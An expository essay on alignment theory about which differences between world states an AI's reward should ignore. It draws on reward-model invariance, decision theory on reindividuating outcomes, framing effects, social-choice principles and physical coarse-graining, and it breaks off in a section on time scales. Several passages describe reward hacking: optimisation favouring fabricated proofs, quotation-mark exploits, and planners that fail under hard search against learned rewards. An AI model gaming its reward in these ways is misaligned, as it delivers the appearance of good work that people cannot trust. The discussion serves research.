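# Choosing which differences between world states an AI's goal should ignore

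## What it means for a goal to ignore a difference

An AI system with a goal treats some possible states of the world as better than others and ignores many differences between them. A household robot that tidies the kitchen should respond to whether the plates are in the cupboard, but not to which of two identical plates is on top. Deciding which differences a system should ignore, and getting a trained system to follow that decision, is a problem in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems pursue what people want from them.

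The problem is harder because people often don't write the goal down. Instead, engineers train a neural network on human judgments and use its output as the goal, so the network ends up ignoring differences that nobody chose to ignore. Ignoring some of them is harmless, but ignoring others determines what the system does once it optimizes strongly for a high score.

### States and groups of states

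A world state is a full description of how things are at one moment, at the level of detail of the AI's model of the world. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses the version common in reinforcement learning (training by reward), which instead scores each step, made up of the state before, the action, and the state after. Scoring states alone is simpler and is enough for the basic ideas.

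*Values*, a page on an online wiki about agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they choose), points out that an agent's values have to refer to its world model, which is much smaller than the world and probably lossy. For example, if a robot's model has no variable for who owns a plate, no reward built on that model can depend on ownership.

A goal is invariant to a change if the change never alters the value the goal assigns. For example, a tidying robot's world might have 16 states, given by four yes/no variables: left shelf tidy, right shelf tidy, lamp on, and radio on. The owner uses the left shelf more, so the reward is two points for a tidy left shelf, one for a tidy right shelf, and nothing for the lamp or the radio.

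| Left shelf | Right shelf | Lamp and radio | States | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tidy | tidy | anything | 4 | 3 |
| tidy | messy | anything | 4 | 2 |
| messy | tidy | anything | 4 | 1 |
| messy | messy | anything | 4 | 0 |

The reward divides the 16 states into four groups of four. Every reward function groups together the states that get the same number, so each state belongs to exactly one group. Mathematicians call such a division a partition, and every goal has one. A reward that gives every state the same number has a single group of 16. A reward that gives every state its own number has 16 groups of one, which means that every difference matters, including differences in the radio. Even this toy world allows about 10.5 billion partitions, so choosing the intended one by luck is unlikely.

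### Symmetries

Listing groups of states one by one quickly becomes impractical, so it is usually easier to name the changes that should make no difference. For the robot, these are doing nothing, flipping the lamp, flipping the radio, and flipping both. Making any two of these changes in a row has the same effect as one of the four, and repeating any of them undoes it. Such a set of operations is a group in the mathematical sense, but the term "symmetry group" avoids confusion with the groups of states in a partition.

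*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) defines the orbit of a state as the set of all states that these operations can reach from it. If both shelves are tidy, the lamp is on and the radio is off, flipping switches reaches only the other three states in which both shelves are tidy. So the orbits are the four rows of the table, and flipping the two switches is enough to define the whole partition. A function f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every operation g in the symmetry group and every state x.

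If the owner stops preferring the left shelf and each tidy shelf earns one point, mirroring the room to swap left and right leaves the reward unchanged. Adding this new symmetry to the switches merges the two middle rows, leaving three groups of 4, 8 and 4 states.

The robot's behaviour, however, should change under the mirror. If the mess moves from the left shelf to the right one, the robot should go right. Its policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) therefore needs to be equivariant, meaning that when the input is transformed, the output transforms in the matching way, or f(g·x) = g·f(x). Under a policy that was invariant to the mirror, the robot would walk to the same side of the room wherever the mess was.

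### How strict the invariance has to be

Exact equality is hard for a neural network to achieve, and for text it is often unclear whether two versions deserve equal scores. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) faced this in *reWordBench* when they tested reward models, which are trained networks that estimate a reward function. One of their changes puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answer. The meaning stays the same, so an ideal reward model should give nearly the same score, but one could also argue that the quotation marks are bad style and deserve a small deduction. They therefore mainly check the ranking. If answer A scored higher than answer B before the change, it should still score higher when both have the quotation marks.

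Preserving the ranking of answers is the easier standard to defend as a test, but it doesn't guarantee that a system trained on the scores will ignore the difference. Suppose a reward model adds five points to anything in quotation marks. If both answers are quoted, both gain five points, their order stays the same, and the model passes. But a system trained to maximise that score also compares quoted answers with unquoted ones, so it will learn to put everything in quotation marks. Only exact invariance both removes that incentive and preserves the ranking. Requiring nearly equal scores removes most of the incentive, but two answers 0.1 points apart can still trade places when each score moves by 0.2.

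### A second meaning of the word

Researchers also use "invariance" for changes to the reward function itself. For example, doubling every number in the robot's table doesn't change how the robot behaves. Skalse and colleagues define an "invariance partition" for anything that can be computed from a reward function, such as the best policy. The partition groups together all the reward functions that give the same result. These groups contain whole reward functions, while the groups in the robot's table contain states.

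Neither meaning determines the other. Negating the robot's reward leaves the 16 states in the same groups but makes the robot wreck the shelves. Adding a bonus for switching on the lamp, with later penalties that exactly cancel it, makes the reward depend on the lamp without changing the best policy. So knowing which states a reward scores equally isn't enough to predict what the system will do, and watching the system won't reveal every difference that affects its reward.

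### Learning the reward from comparisons

Most reward models for language systems learn from comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual link between the numbers and the choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

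P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the person picks A. The chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point and to 95% if it leads by three. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is about 0.05 if the model puts the chosen answer three points ahead, and about 3.05 if three points behind.

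The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change it either. This is invariance in the second sense, meaning that we cannot detect the change to the reward from the data.

The formula also doesn't represent why people chose an answer. If people preferred the more accurate answers and these happened to be longer, length explains the data about as well as accuracy does. A reward model based on this formula therefore misses the ideal described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, where Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) assume that the true reward depends on the question and on "causal" attributes of the answer, such as factuality and relevance. Once those are fixed, length and formatting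 should add nothing.

Training or search then uses the reward model as a target, which makes these mistakes matter more than they might if it only graded answers picked at random. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model as a compression that gives many different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score equally. If fabricated proofs are easier to produce, optimisation drifts towards them. A candidate's score is also its true value plus the model's error, so choosing the highest score out of hundreds favours candidates the model overrates.

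Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured this in simulated robots in *Goodhart in the Planner*. Their planner samples 256 candidate plans around a policy copied from demonstrations, scores them with a learned reward, and executes an average weighted towards the top scorers. For a drawer-opening task, the reward model learned from 300 comparisons that one author labelled without knowing the true scores. Where the labeller made a choice, it matched the true ranking on 97.6% of pairs. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but in none of the 20 with hard search.

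The damage came mainly from the learned reward, not from search itself. In a running task, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980 with the true reward but cut it from 480 to 262 with a learned reward. On a hopping robot, hard search did worse even with the true reward, so the planner was partly responsible there. Bakshi and Bose also prove that an error common to all the candidate plans does no harm. The damage comes from how much the error varies between plans, which means the reward model is responding to differences in the wrong way.

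Training a reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. If M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the optimised policy may move from the original one, the attainable gain in true quality grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K. If this relationship holds, doubling the gain when data is the limiting factor means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. That is a good reason to look for other ways to get a reward model to ignore the right differences.

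### Two kinds of error

Excess sensitivity is the error of responding to a difference that should be ignored, and excess invariance is the error of ignoring one that matters. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) reports examples of both from tests of three automatic essay graders. Adding three words to a 350-word essay could change the predicted score by 50%. Yet deleting 40% of the words, which left broken sentences, changed the score from one of the systems by less than 1%.

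Newer graders seem better. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that a grader built on a large language model was generally robust to meaningless padding, spelling errors and how sophisticated the writing was. It graded short answers in a test of judgment in practical situations, where polished prose doesn't matter. Whether a grader ignores too much depends on what the score is for, and ignoring the quality of the writing would be a serious defect in an English composition exam.

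One reward can contain both errors without their being obvious. Suppose the tidying robot learns to value a tidy left shelf at two points and a lit lamp at one. The reward still divides the states into four groups of four, as the owner intended, but the robot responds to the lamp and ignores the right shelf.

Training a model to give the same output under small changes can reduce excess sensitivity, but it can also make the model ignore changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows this with classifiers of handwritten digits. Engineers had made these classifiers robust to any change below a certain size, assuming that small changes in the pixels would not alter the digit. But changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. One classifier was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test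 images as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4. On images altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time, because people now saw a different digit and the classifier did not change its answer.

A fully correct measure of "small" would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as the original task. If a measure always placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, one could classify any new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The same reasoning suggests that finding a complete account of the differences a reward should ignore is at least as hard as knowing the goal. A partial account requires less, since the robot's owner can declare the lamp irrelevant without deciding anything about the shelves.

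### The order of the work

Someone first has to decide which differences should count, which is partly a moral question. Physics offers some ways to group states, such as using temperature and pressure in place of the positions of countless molecules, and theories about which concepts are natural offer others. The next step is to find out which differences the reward data don't settle. Where the task has a known symmetry, such as the robot's mirror symmetry, engineers can build it into the learned reward. To find any remaining excess sensitivity, they can change something irrelevant and see whether the score changes, then try to train the reward not to respond. They then have to check whether the reward now misses differences that matter, since the training may have caused this. Finally, the choice has to keep working as the AI learns, because its model of the world may lose the variables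 used to specify "ignore the lamp".

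## Deciding which differences are allowed to count

A designer who chooses what a goal should ignore is deciding when two outcomes count as the same. Philosophers and economists have argued about this for decades, mostly while asking what makes a person's preferences rational. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that consistent preferences aren't enough to make a choice of differences acceptable, since nobody can tell whether preferences contradict each other before deciding which differences count.

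### Maurice and the mountains

In Broome's example, a man called Maurice stays at home when the alternative is a trip to Rome, because cities bore him. He chooses Rome when the alternative is mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he goes mountaineering when the alternative is staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, adds that Maurice sees choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured, which explains why he doesn't think that choice is cowardly.

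Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Maurice's preferences go round in a circle instead, and no reward function could reproduce them with one number per destination. Yet he has sensible reasons for each choice. The usual repair is to describe the outcomes more finely, which means splitting "home" in two. The numbers then work:

home, not a coward (3) > Rome (2) > mountaineering (1) > home, as a coward (0)

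Unfortunately, this repair can remove any circle of preferences. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who only wants a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings about particular pairings. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's circle disappears too. So if any difference may distinguish two outcomes, transitivity rules out no set of preferences.

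A standard argument for transitivity is that someone with circular preferences will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but poorer. Maurice can answer that he isn't back where he started, because being at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome. As Filipović points out, the argument only works if we have already decided to describe outcomes coarsely, as goods that people trade.

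### Justifiers and the Humean reply

Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. He calls such a difference a justifier. He thinks it would be equivalent to allow every distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in a justifier. A reward function works more like this second version, since it keeps the states separate and gives some of them the same number.

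For Broome, a justifier has to make the outcome better or worse. If staying at home really is cowardly once Maurice has turned down the mountains, he may treat "home" as two different outcomes. Herb presumably can't do the same with "Fiat", because the return on the shares doesn't depend on what else was on offer.

Other cases are harder. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after refusing to climb one. We then have to decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse or is something Maurice should get over. If the feeling counts, it's unclear why Herb's dislike of certain pairings shouldn't. To decide, we already need to know which feelings are good reasons, but the principle was supposed to determine that.

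Followers of David Hume reject the idea of a justifier. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome separates extreme Humeans, who think no preferences are irrational, from moderate ones, who think some are irrational in combination, such as circular ones. Broome argues that the moderates' rule against circles is empty if they allow every distinction between outcomes, and that disallowing some distinctions means calling certain preferences irrational in themselves, which no Humean can do.

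In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier defends the moderate Humean by asking whether Maurice would prefer staying at home to mountaineering if staying involved no cowardice. Maurice can never face this choice, because he thinks staying at home is always cowardly when the mountains are the alternative, but he can imagine it. If he says no, his preferences are inconsistent even after "home" is split into separate options, so transitivity still rules out some preferences. Filipović objects that Herb can pass the same test by sincerely ranking "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" above Volkswagen.

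In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) also thinks Dreier's test fails, but for a different reason. He describes a woman who makes the same three choices as Maurice because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She prefers mountaineering to home in any version, so she fails the test, though her preferences seem as reasonable as his. Mamou answers that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything the agent cares about. Judging whether that description is a good one requires a separate theory, which nobody has yet written. But on this view Herb is still rational, because he cares about the pairings.

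None of these replies gives us a way to accept Maurice and reject Herb. That may not bother a Humean, who denies only that reason can rule out a preference. The owner of a tidying robot can still tell it to ignore the lamp because she doesn't care about the lamp. But then she has used her values to decide which differences count, and checks her preferences for consistency afterwards. Filipović prefers to give up the finer descriptions and accept that transitivity is required in some kinds of decision but not in others. On this view too, someone has to decide which kind each decision belongs to.

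### Two descriptions of one outcome

Maurice insists that his two versions of staying at home are different. In other cases, people agree that two descriptions refer to the same outcome and still choose differently. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. Another 155 people read about the same two programs described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

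These answers violate a principle often called description invariance, which is that a preference shouldn't depend on how someone describes the options. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman apply it to any two descriptions that the decision maker would, on reflection, regard as the same problem. They consider it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

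Asking what a person would accept on reflection is easier than deciding what counts as a justifier, but it shows only that two answers should match, not which one is right. Kahneman and Tversky found that people who had answered both versions, and were puzzled by the conflict, still wanted the safe option when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about deaths, even though they also wanted to be consistent.

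One way to guarantee consistency is to translate every version of a problem into a single standard form before choosing. For a public health policy, the standard form might be a number of deaths. But Kahneman and Tversky ask whether to count all deaths, deaths from any disease, or only deaths from the disease in question. Two policies can be equal by one of these counts and differ by another, so choosing a standard form means deciding which differences matter.

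There is also a good argument that people should sometimes respond to the wording. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, point out that a listener usually learns a fact from a speaker, whose choice of words can carry information. Suppose a doctor says "80% survive" 70% of the time when a treatment is better than the usual one and 40% of the time when it is worse, and otherwise says "20% die". If the patient initially thinks the two are equally likely, hearing "80% survive" should raise the chance of "better" to about 64%, and hearing "20% die" should lower it to about 33%. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever speakers' wording tends to vary with something that matters to the choice.

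Sher and McKenzie conclude that two descriptions are equivalent for a decision only if the listener can't infer anything relevant from the speaker's choice between them. They report strong evidence that wording carries such information when it describes a single proportion, like a survival rate, but find the evidence less clear for choices between a gamble and a certain outcome, as in the disease problem. So ignoring the wording is a good rule if someone picked the wording by tossing a coin, but a worse one if a doctor picked it, because the doctor's choice may carry relevant information.

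José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Against extensionality*, where he says it can be rational to rank an outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that both describe the same outcome. His example is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who thinks of his duties as a vassal when he sees the king's murder one way and of his ambition when he sees it another way. Weisel and Zultan (2022) reply in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* that this confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Their reply seems right, at least for a goal that has to give each outcome one number. Macbeth can like one aspect of the murder and hate another, but he still has to decide whether to commit it.

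### Preferences built on properties

Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed a model that keeps aspects and outcomes apart. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, start from a set of alternatives and a set of properties that each alternative either has or lacks. At any time, a person attends to only some of these properties, and this set M is the person's motivational state. A person's preferences are property-based if a single ranking ≥ of combinations of properties generates their preferences in every state M:

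x is at least as good as y in state M exactly when {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

Their example is a choice between four cakes, which are either sweet or not and either healthy or not. The person ranks the combinations in the order sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither. This one ranking gives different preferences depending on what the person attends to:

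| Properties attended to | Ranking of the cakes | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| sweet, healthy | sweet healthy > plain healthy > sweet unhealthy > plain unhealthy | 4 |
| sweet | both sweet cakes > both plain cakes | 2 |
| healthy | both healthy cakes > both unhealthy cakes | 2 |
| none | all four equal | 1 |

Each row partitions the same four cakes differently. Three properties can produce at most eight groups, because each alternative either has or lacks each property.

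Dietrich and List derive this structure from two axioms. The first, an invariance, is that a person is indifferent between alternatives that have the same properties in M, no matter how else they differ. The second is that adding new properties to M doesn't change the preference between two alternatives that both lack them. For example, starting to care about whether cakes contain nuts shouldn't change how someone ranks two cakes without nuts. They prove that these axioms hold exactly when preferences are property-based, provided that whenever two motivational states are possible, the state containing only their shared properties is possible too.

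They also consider a stronger axiom, under which taking another property into account also wouldn't change the preference between two alternatives that both have it. This is too strict in general. Someone might like milk in tea, but not together with lemon, because the milk curdles. If they attend only to milk, they prefer the cup with milk. Once they notice that both cups contain lemon, they prefer the cup without milk. A property that two outcomes share can therefore still affect which is better, so it would be a mistake to delete it from the description because it is the same in both.

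The model describes which properties motivate a person. To represent which ones should, Dietrich and List add a second function, which assigns to each context the properties a person ought to consider in it. They can then compare those properties with the ones the person actually responds to. For instance, someone hiring a violinist might respond to a candidate's appearance when only the playing should count, while someone casting a film might have good reason to consider both.

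### Principles that exclude information

The economist Amartya Sen analyzed moral principles by the information they exclude. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen 1977) treats conditions on judgments about social welfare as ways to make some kinds of information inadmissible, so that the evaluation does not depend on that information. *Information and invariance in normative choice* (Sen 1986) extends the idea to any principle of choice and traces it back to Immanuel Kant's demand that we judge similar cases alike. This demand excludes very little until we say what makes cases similar. After that, we may not treat people differently on any other ground.

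One such condition is anonymity, under which it doesn't matter who occupies which position, so the world would be no better or worse if Ann and Bea swapped lives. Another is welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state depends only on how well off each person is. It excludes everything else, including rights, promises and how the state came about. Suppose Ann's welfare is 8 and Bea's is 7 in two states. In one, Ann paid a tax that went to Bea, and in the other, Bea robbed her. If the numbers already include Ann's fear and anger, a welfarist has to call the two states equally good.

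Sen notes that informational constraints are usually implicit, so a person can endorse a principle without noticing what it excludes. A practical way to find these exclusions is to look for two states that the principle treats as equal and ask whether they really are.

Dietrich and List use their model to describe several familiar theories in these terms. A self-interested person considers only what happens to them. A utilitarian considers everyone's welfare and adds it up. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls considers the resources of the worst-off members of society. The effect is easy to see in a society of three people, with one number for how well off each of them is:

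| What counts | Ranking of (9, 2, 1), (4, 4, 4) and (1, 2, 9) |
|---|---|
| the first person's level | (9, 2, 1) > (4, 4, 4) > (1, 2, 9) |
| the total | all three equal |
| the lowest level | (4, 4, 4) > the other two, which are equal |
| the highest level | the other two, which are equal > (4, 4, 4) |

Only the self-interested ranking violates anonymity, since (9, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 9) differ only in who has what. The last two rows both follow the rule that more is better and differ only in whose level counts. Dietrich and List observe that the same ranking of combinations can produce both, if different properties are treated as relevant. So the choice of what to ignore can turn a rule that favours the poorest into one that favours the richest.

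### When attractive invariances conflict

In an infinite population, anonymity can contradict the Pareto principle, the principle that one world is better than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. Both seem about as safe as a moral principle can be.

Two worlds contain the same infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the first world, every even-numbered person is happy and the others are not. In the second, only persons 4, 8, 12 and so on are happy. Reassigning the lives in the first world can produce the second. Each happy life goes to the person with twice the number, so person 2's goes to person 4 and person 4's goes to person 8. The unhappy lives fill the remaining places in order, so person 1 keeps theirs, person 3's goes to person 2, and person 5's goes to person 3. Every life goes to exactly one person, and every person gets exactly one life.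 Under full anonymity, which allows any such reassignment, the two worlds are equally good. But the first world is better for persons 2, 6, 10 and so on, and worse for nobody, so by the Pareto principle it is better.

This can't happen in a finite population, because reassigning lives leaves the number of happy people unchanged, while making someone happy at nobody's expense raises it. The same reasoning suggests a compromise in which only reassignments that move finitely many people are allowed. This weaker anonymity never conflicts with the Pareto principle, but it doesn't determine whether a world where the odd-numbered people are happy is as good as one where the even-numbered people are, since turning one into the other requires moving infinitely many people.

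One way to try to fill that gap is to declare one more change irrelevant, in which everyone swaps lives with a neighbour, 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. On its own, this is harmless because each pair has as many happy people after the swap as before, so nobody can gain unless their neighbour loses. Pairing 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on, with person 1 left alone, is harmless for the same reason.

Each invariance passed its own check, but combining the two creates a conflict. In the first world, all the odd-numbered people are happy. The first swap makes the even-numbered people happy instead, and the second moves their happiness to persons 3, 5, 7 and so on. A goal that ignores both swaps must treat the first and last worlds as equal, although person 1 has lost their happiness and nobody has gained any.

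Finite cases can go wrong in a similar way. A teacher might decide that one more spelling mistake never makes an essay worse. If a grading system follows this rule exactly, two mistakes are no worse than one, three are no worse than two, and an essay with a mistake in every word gets the same score as a clean one. The teacher probably meant a different rule, either that one mistake matters very little or that a few mistakes don't matter at all.

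### What to write down

A designer can avoid some of these problems by keeping a written record of each decision. It needs to state the difference, whether it counts, why, and in which contexts the verdict changes. For some of the cases above, it might look like this:

| Difference | Verdict | Reason | When the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp on or off | ignore | the room is equally tidy | someone is asleep in the room |
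| staying at home with or without having refused the mountains | count | refusing was cowardly | a storm had made the climb unsafe |
| "80% survive" or "20% die" | ignore | the statistics are the same | a doctor chose the wording and knows more |
| which of two people gets a benefit | ignore | nobody's welfare counts for more | one of them was promised it |

The first column should use the terms that the people affected think in, because their values depend on variables in their own models of the world. The second column should sometimes say "undecided", which is better than making up an answer. One of the later training methods sorts pairs of prompts into invariant, dependent and agnostic, and uses "agnostic" for such cases.

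The last column matters because without it, a list of things to ignore would apply in every situation. If the robot's list contains only "ignore the lamp", the robot will ignore the lamp even when switching it on would wake a guest.

The reasons help a designer decide which entry to weaken or drop when two conflict. Suppose the designer has written down both full anonymity and the Pareto principle. If the reason for anonymity was that no individual should get special treatment, the designer can weaken it to allow only finite reassignments and keep Pareto, because the weaker version still prevents anyone from being singled out. If the reason was that only the overall pattern of lives matters, not whose lives they are, weakening anonymity would defeat its purpose, so the designer has to drop Pareto instead.

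## Taking candidates from coarse-graining in physics

Physicists can predict a system well while ignoring almost all its detail. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer can work out how hard it pushes on a piston from its temperature and density. Coarse-graining means replacing detailed states with groups of them. Coarse-graining is a natural place to look for differences that an AI's goal could ignore, because physicists have tests for whether a grouping leaves out anything important for prediction. But a goal also has to reflect what people care about.

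### Microstates and macrostates

A microstate is a complete description of a physical system, such as the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas. A macrostate is the group of all microstates with the same values of a few large-scale quantities, such as temperature, pressure and volume. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, notes that experimenters seldom use more than four of these quantities, even for a system of 10²⁴ atoms. Macrostates partition the microstates, just as the tidying robot's four reward levels partition its 16 room states.

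The definition doesn't specify which quantities to use. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore give the example of an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, where measuring pressure and volume produces the same groups as measuring temperature and entropy. Other choices produce different groups. Someone studying how a fluid flows needs its density at every point, while someone who only wants the average density needs one number. Both levels of description have well-tested theories, so experiments can't show that either is the correct one.

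Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, agree that "looking macroscopically the same" has no unique precise definition, but argue that this matters less in systems with many particles. They are concerned with a macrostate's entropy, which is a constant times the logarithm of the size of its group of states, and reasonable ways of drawing the boundaries between groups give nearly the same value. This is less reassuring for an AI's goal, because two partitions can have groups of almost equal size and still differ in whether they put two particular states in the same group.

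### Groups that predict their own future

With a good grouping, knowing the current group should be enough to work out the probability of each possible next group. The usual setting for this test is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The chain is lumpable for a given partition if the groups also form a Markov chain, whatever mix of states the system starts in. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates the exact condition from a textbook by Kemeny and Snell. For any two groups A and B, the total probability of moving into B must be the same from every state in A.

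Suppose a chain has three states, a, b and c, and we merge a and b into a group G. The table gives two versions of the chain, which differ only in how b behaves.

| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| b, first version | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b, second version | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first version, the system leaves G with probability 0.2 whether it is in a or b, so the merger is exact. In the second version, the probability depends on the hidden mix. If p is the chance that a system in G is in a, it leaves with probability

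0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.4p

This probability also changes over time. When the system has just arrived from c, p is 0.5 and the chance of leaving on the next step is 40%. Systems in b tend to leave sooner, so if the system is still in G one step later, it is probably in a. The chance of leaving is then 33%. After another step in G it falls to 28%, and it keeps falling towards 20%. An observer who sees only G and c can therefore forecast better by remembering how long the system has been in G. Physicists call this a memory effect.

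Symmetry is one way to find exact mergers. If swapping some states leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, we can merge the states that the swaps connect. Atay and colleagues give the example of weather in the Land of Oz, where rain and snow are each followed by sun a quarter of the time. Swapping rain and snow leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can merge them into "bad weather". But exact mergers don't require symmetry. If b in the first version moved to a with probability 0.8 instead of staying where it is, swapping a and b would change the probabilities, but the merger would still be exact.

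The obvious summary of a system can fail this test. Atay and colleagues study a model of 100 people in two communities of 50, where each person's opinion is either yes or no. At each step, one person meets another, usually from the same community, and tends to copy their opinion. The total number of people who say yes fails the test because opinions can change at different rates in states with the same total. The total is 50 when one community all says yes and the other all says no, and people then seldom meet anyone they disagree with. It is also 50 when both communities are evenly split, but opinions then change much more often. Counting the people who say yes in each community separately makes the grouping exact. This gives 2,601 groups instead of 101, still far fewer than the about 10³⁰ microstates.

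Merging states typically destroys the Markov property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) says that some chains have no exact grouping except the two trivial ones, which put every state in its own group or all states in a single group. Predictability alone isn't enough for choosing a goal, because we can predict with certainty that the system will stay in the single group, but a goal with only one group ignores every difference between states.

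The condition is also much more useful for checking a grouping than for finding one. Jacobi and Görnerup (2007), in *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains*, point out that even moderately sized chains have too many partitions to check. A chain with twenty states has about 52 trillion. They narrow the search with eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that are only rescaled when multiplied by the transition matrix. States that belong together have equal entries in some of these lists. In the first version of the chain above, a and b have the same entry in the eigenvector (1, 1, −5). *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) still calls finding the right partition "the primary challenge".

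### Starting from what someone observes

Shalizi and Moore propose a way to get from an arbitrary first choice of groups to a good one. They start with the quantities that someone can measure and wants to predict, and group the microstates by the current values of those quantities. They then check whether earlier measurements would improve the forecast. If so, they group histories of measurements, putting two together only when both histories give the same probabilities for everything that comes next. They call these groups causal states, which are the coarsest groups that keep all the information the measurements contain about their own future.

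For example, the position of a particle moving at constant velocity isn't enough to predict its next position. Two successive positions give the velocity, and position and velocity together are enough. In the second version of the three-state chain, someone who sees only G and c could track the time since the last visit to c, or look for an instrument that distinguishes a from b.

The procedure can also remove distinctions. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals line up along a direction, but their two ends are equivalent. If an instrument recorded this direction as an arrow, which way the arrow pointed would be random, so merging opposite arrows loses nothing. Other variables stop being useful for prediction over time. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, last year's readings don't help predict this year's, so the procedure merges all the readings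 into a single group.

Shalizi and Moore conclude that macrostates are both subjective and objective. People choose what to measure and predict, since "Nature has no preferred questions," but the physics then determines which groups of microstates they need.

This suggests starting with the variables people care about, which for the tidying robot's owner are the shelves. Whether the shelves will still be tidy tomorrow may depend on whether the cat is in the room, so the robot's model should include the cat. The reward can stay the same wherever the cat is, even though the robot uses the cat's position to plan. A goal can therefore use a coarser partition than the model that predicts its outcomes. A related test, bisimulation, requires merged states to have equal rewards as well as matching futures.

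When several groupings predict their own futures, Shalizi and Moore can compare how efficiently they do so. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, they calculate that specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87%) help predict the energy a millisecond later. For the full microstate, the share is only about half, even when predicting a nanosecond ahead. This is a good reason to describe argon by its energy if the aim is to predict its energy, but someone still has to decide that energy is worth predicting.

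### Fast and slow changes

An inexact merger can still work well if the system moves around inside each group much faster than it moves between groups. *Stochastic thermodynamics under coarse-graining* (Esposito, 2011) shows that the rate of moving between groups is an average of the microscopic rates, weighted by the hidden mix of states inside the group. In the three-state example, this average is 0.6 − 0.4p. If the mix settles before the system is likely to leave the group, the average is effectively constant.

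Suppose the system switches between a and b with probability 0.5 at each step, and leaves for c with probability 0.0002 from a and 0.0006 from b. These leaving rates still differ threefold, so the merger isn't exact. But the system switches between a and b more than a thousand times on average before it leaves, which keeps p very close to 0.5. An observer who uses a leaving probability of 0.0004 will rarely go wrong.

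Schulman and Gaveau, in *Coarse grains*, use this separation of time scales to choose the groups in the first place. They put two states together if the system can get from one to the other quickly. One of their measures of the distance between states x and y is

−log(probability of being in x after t steps, starting from y)

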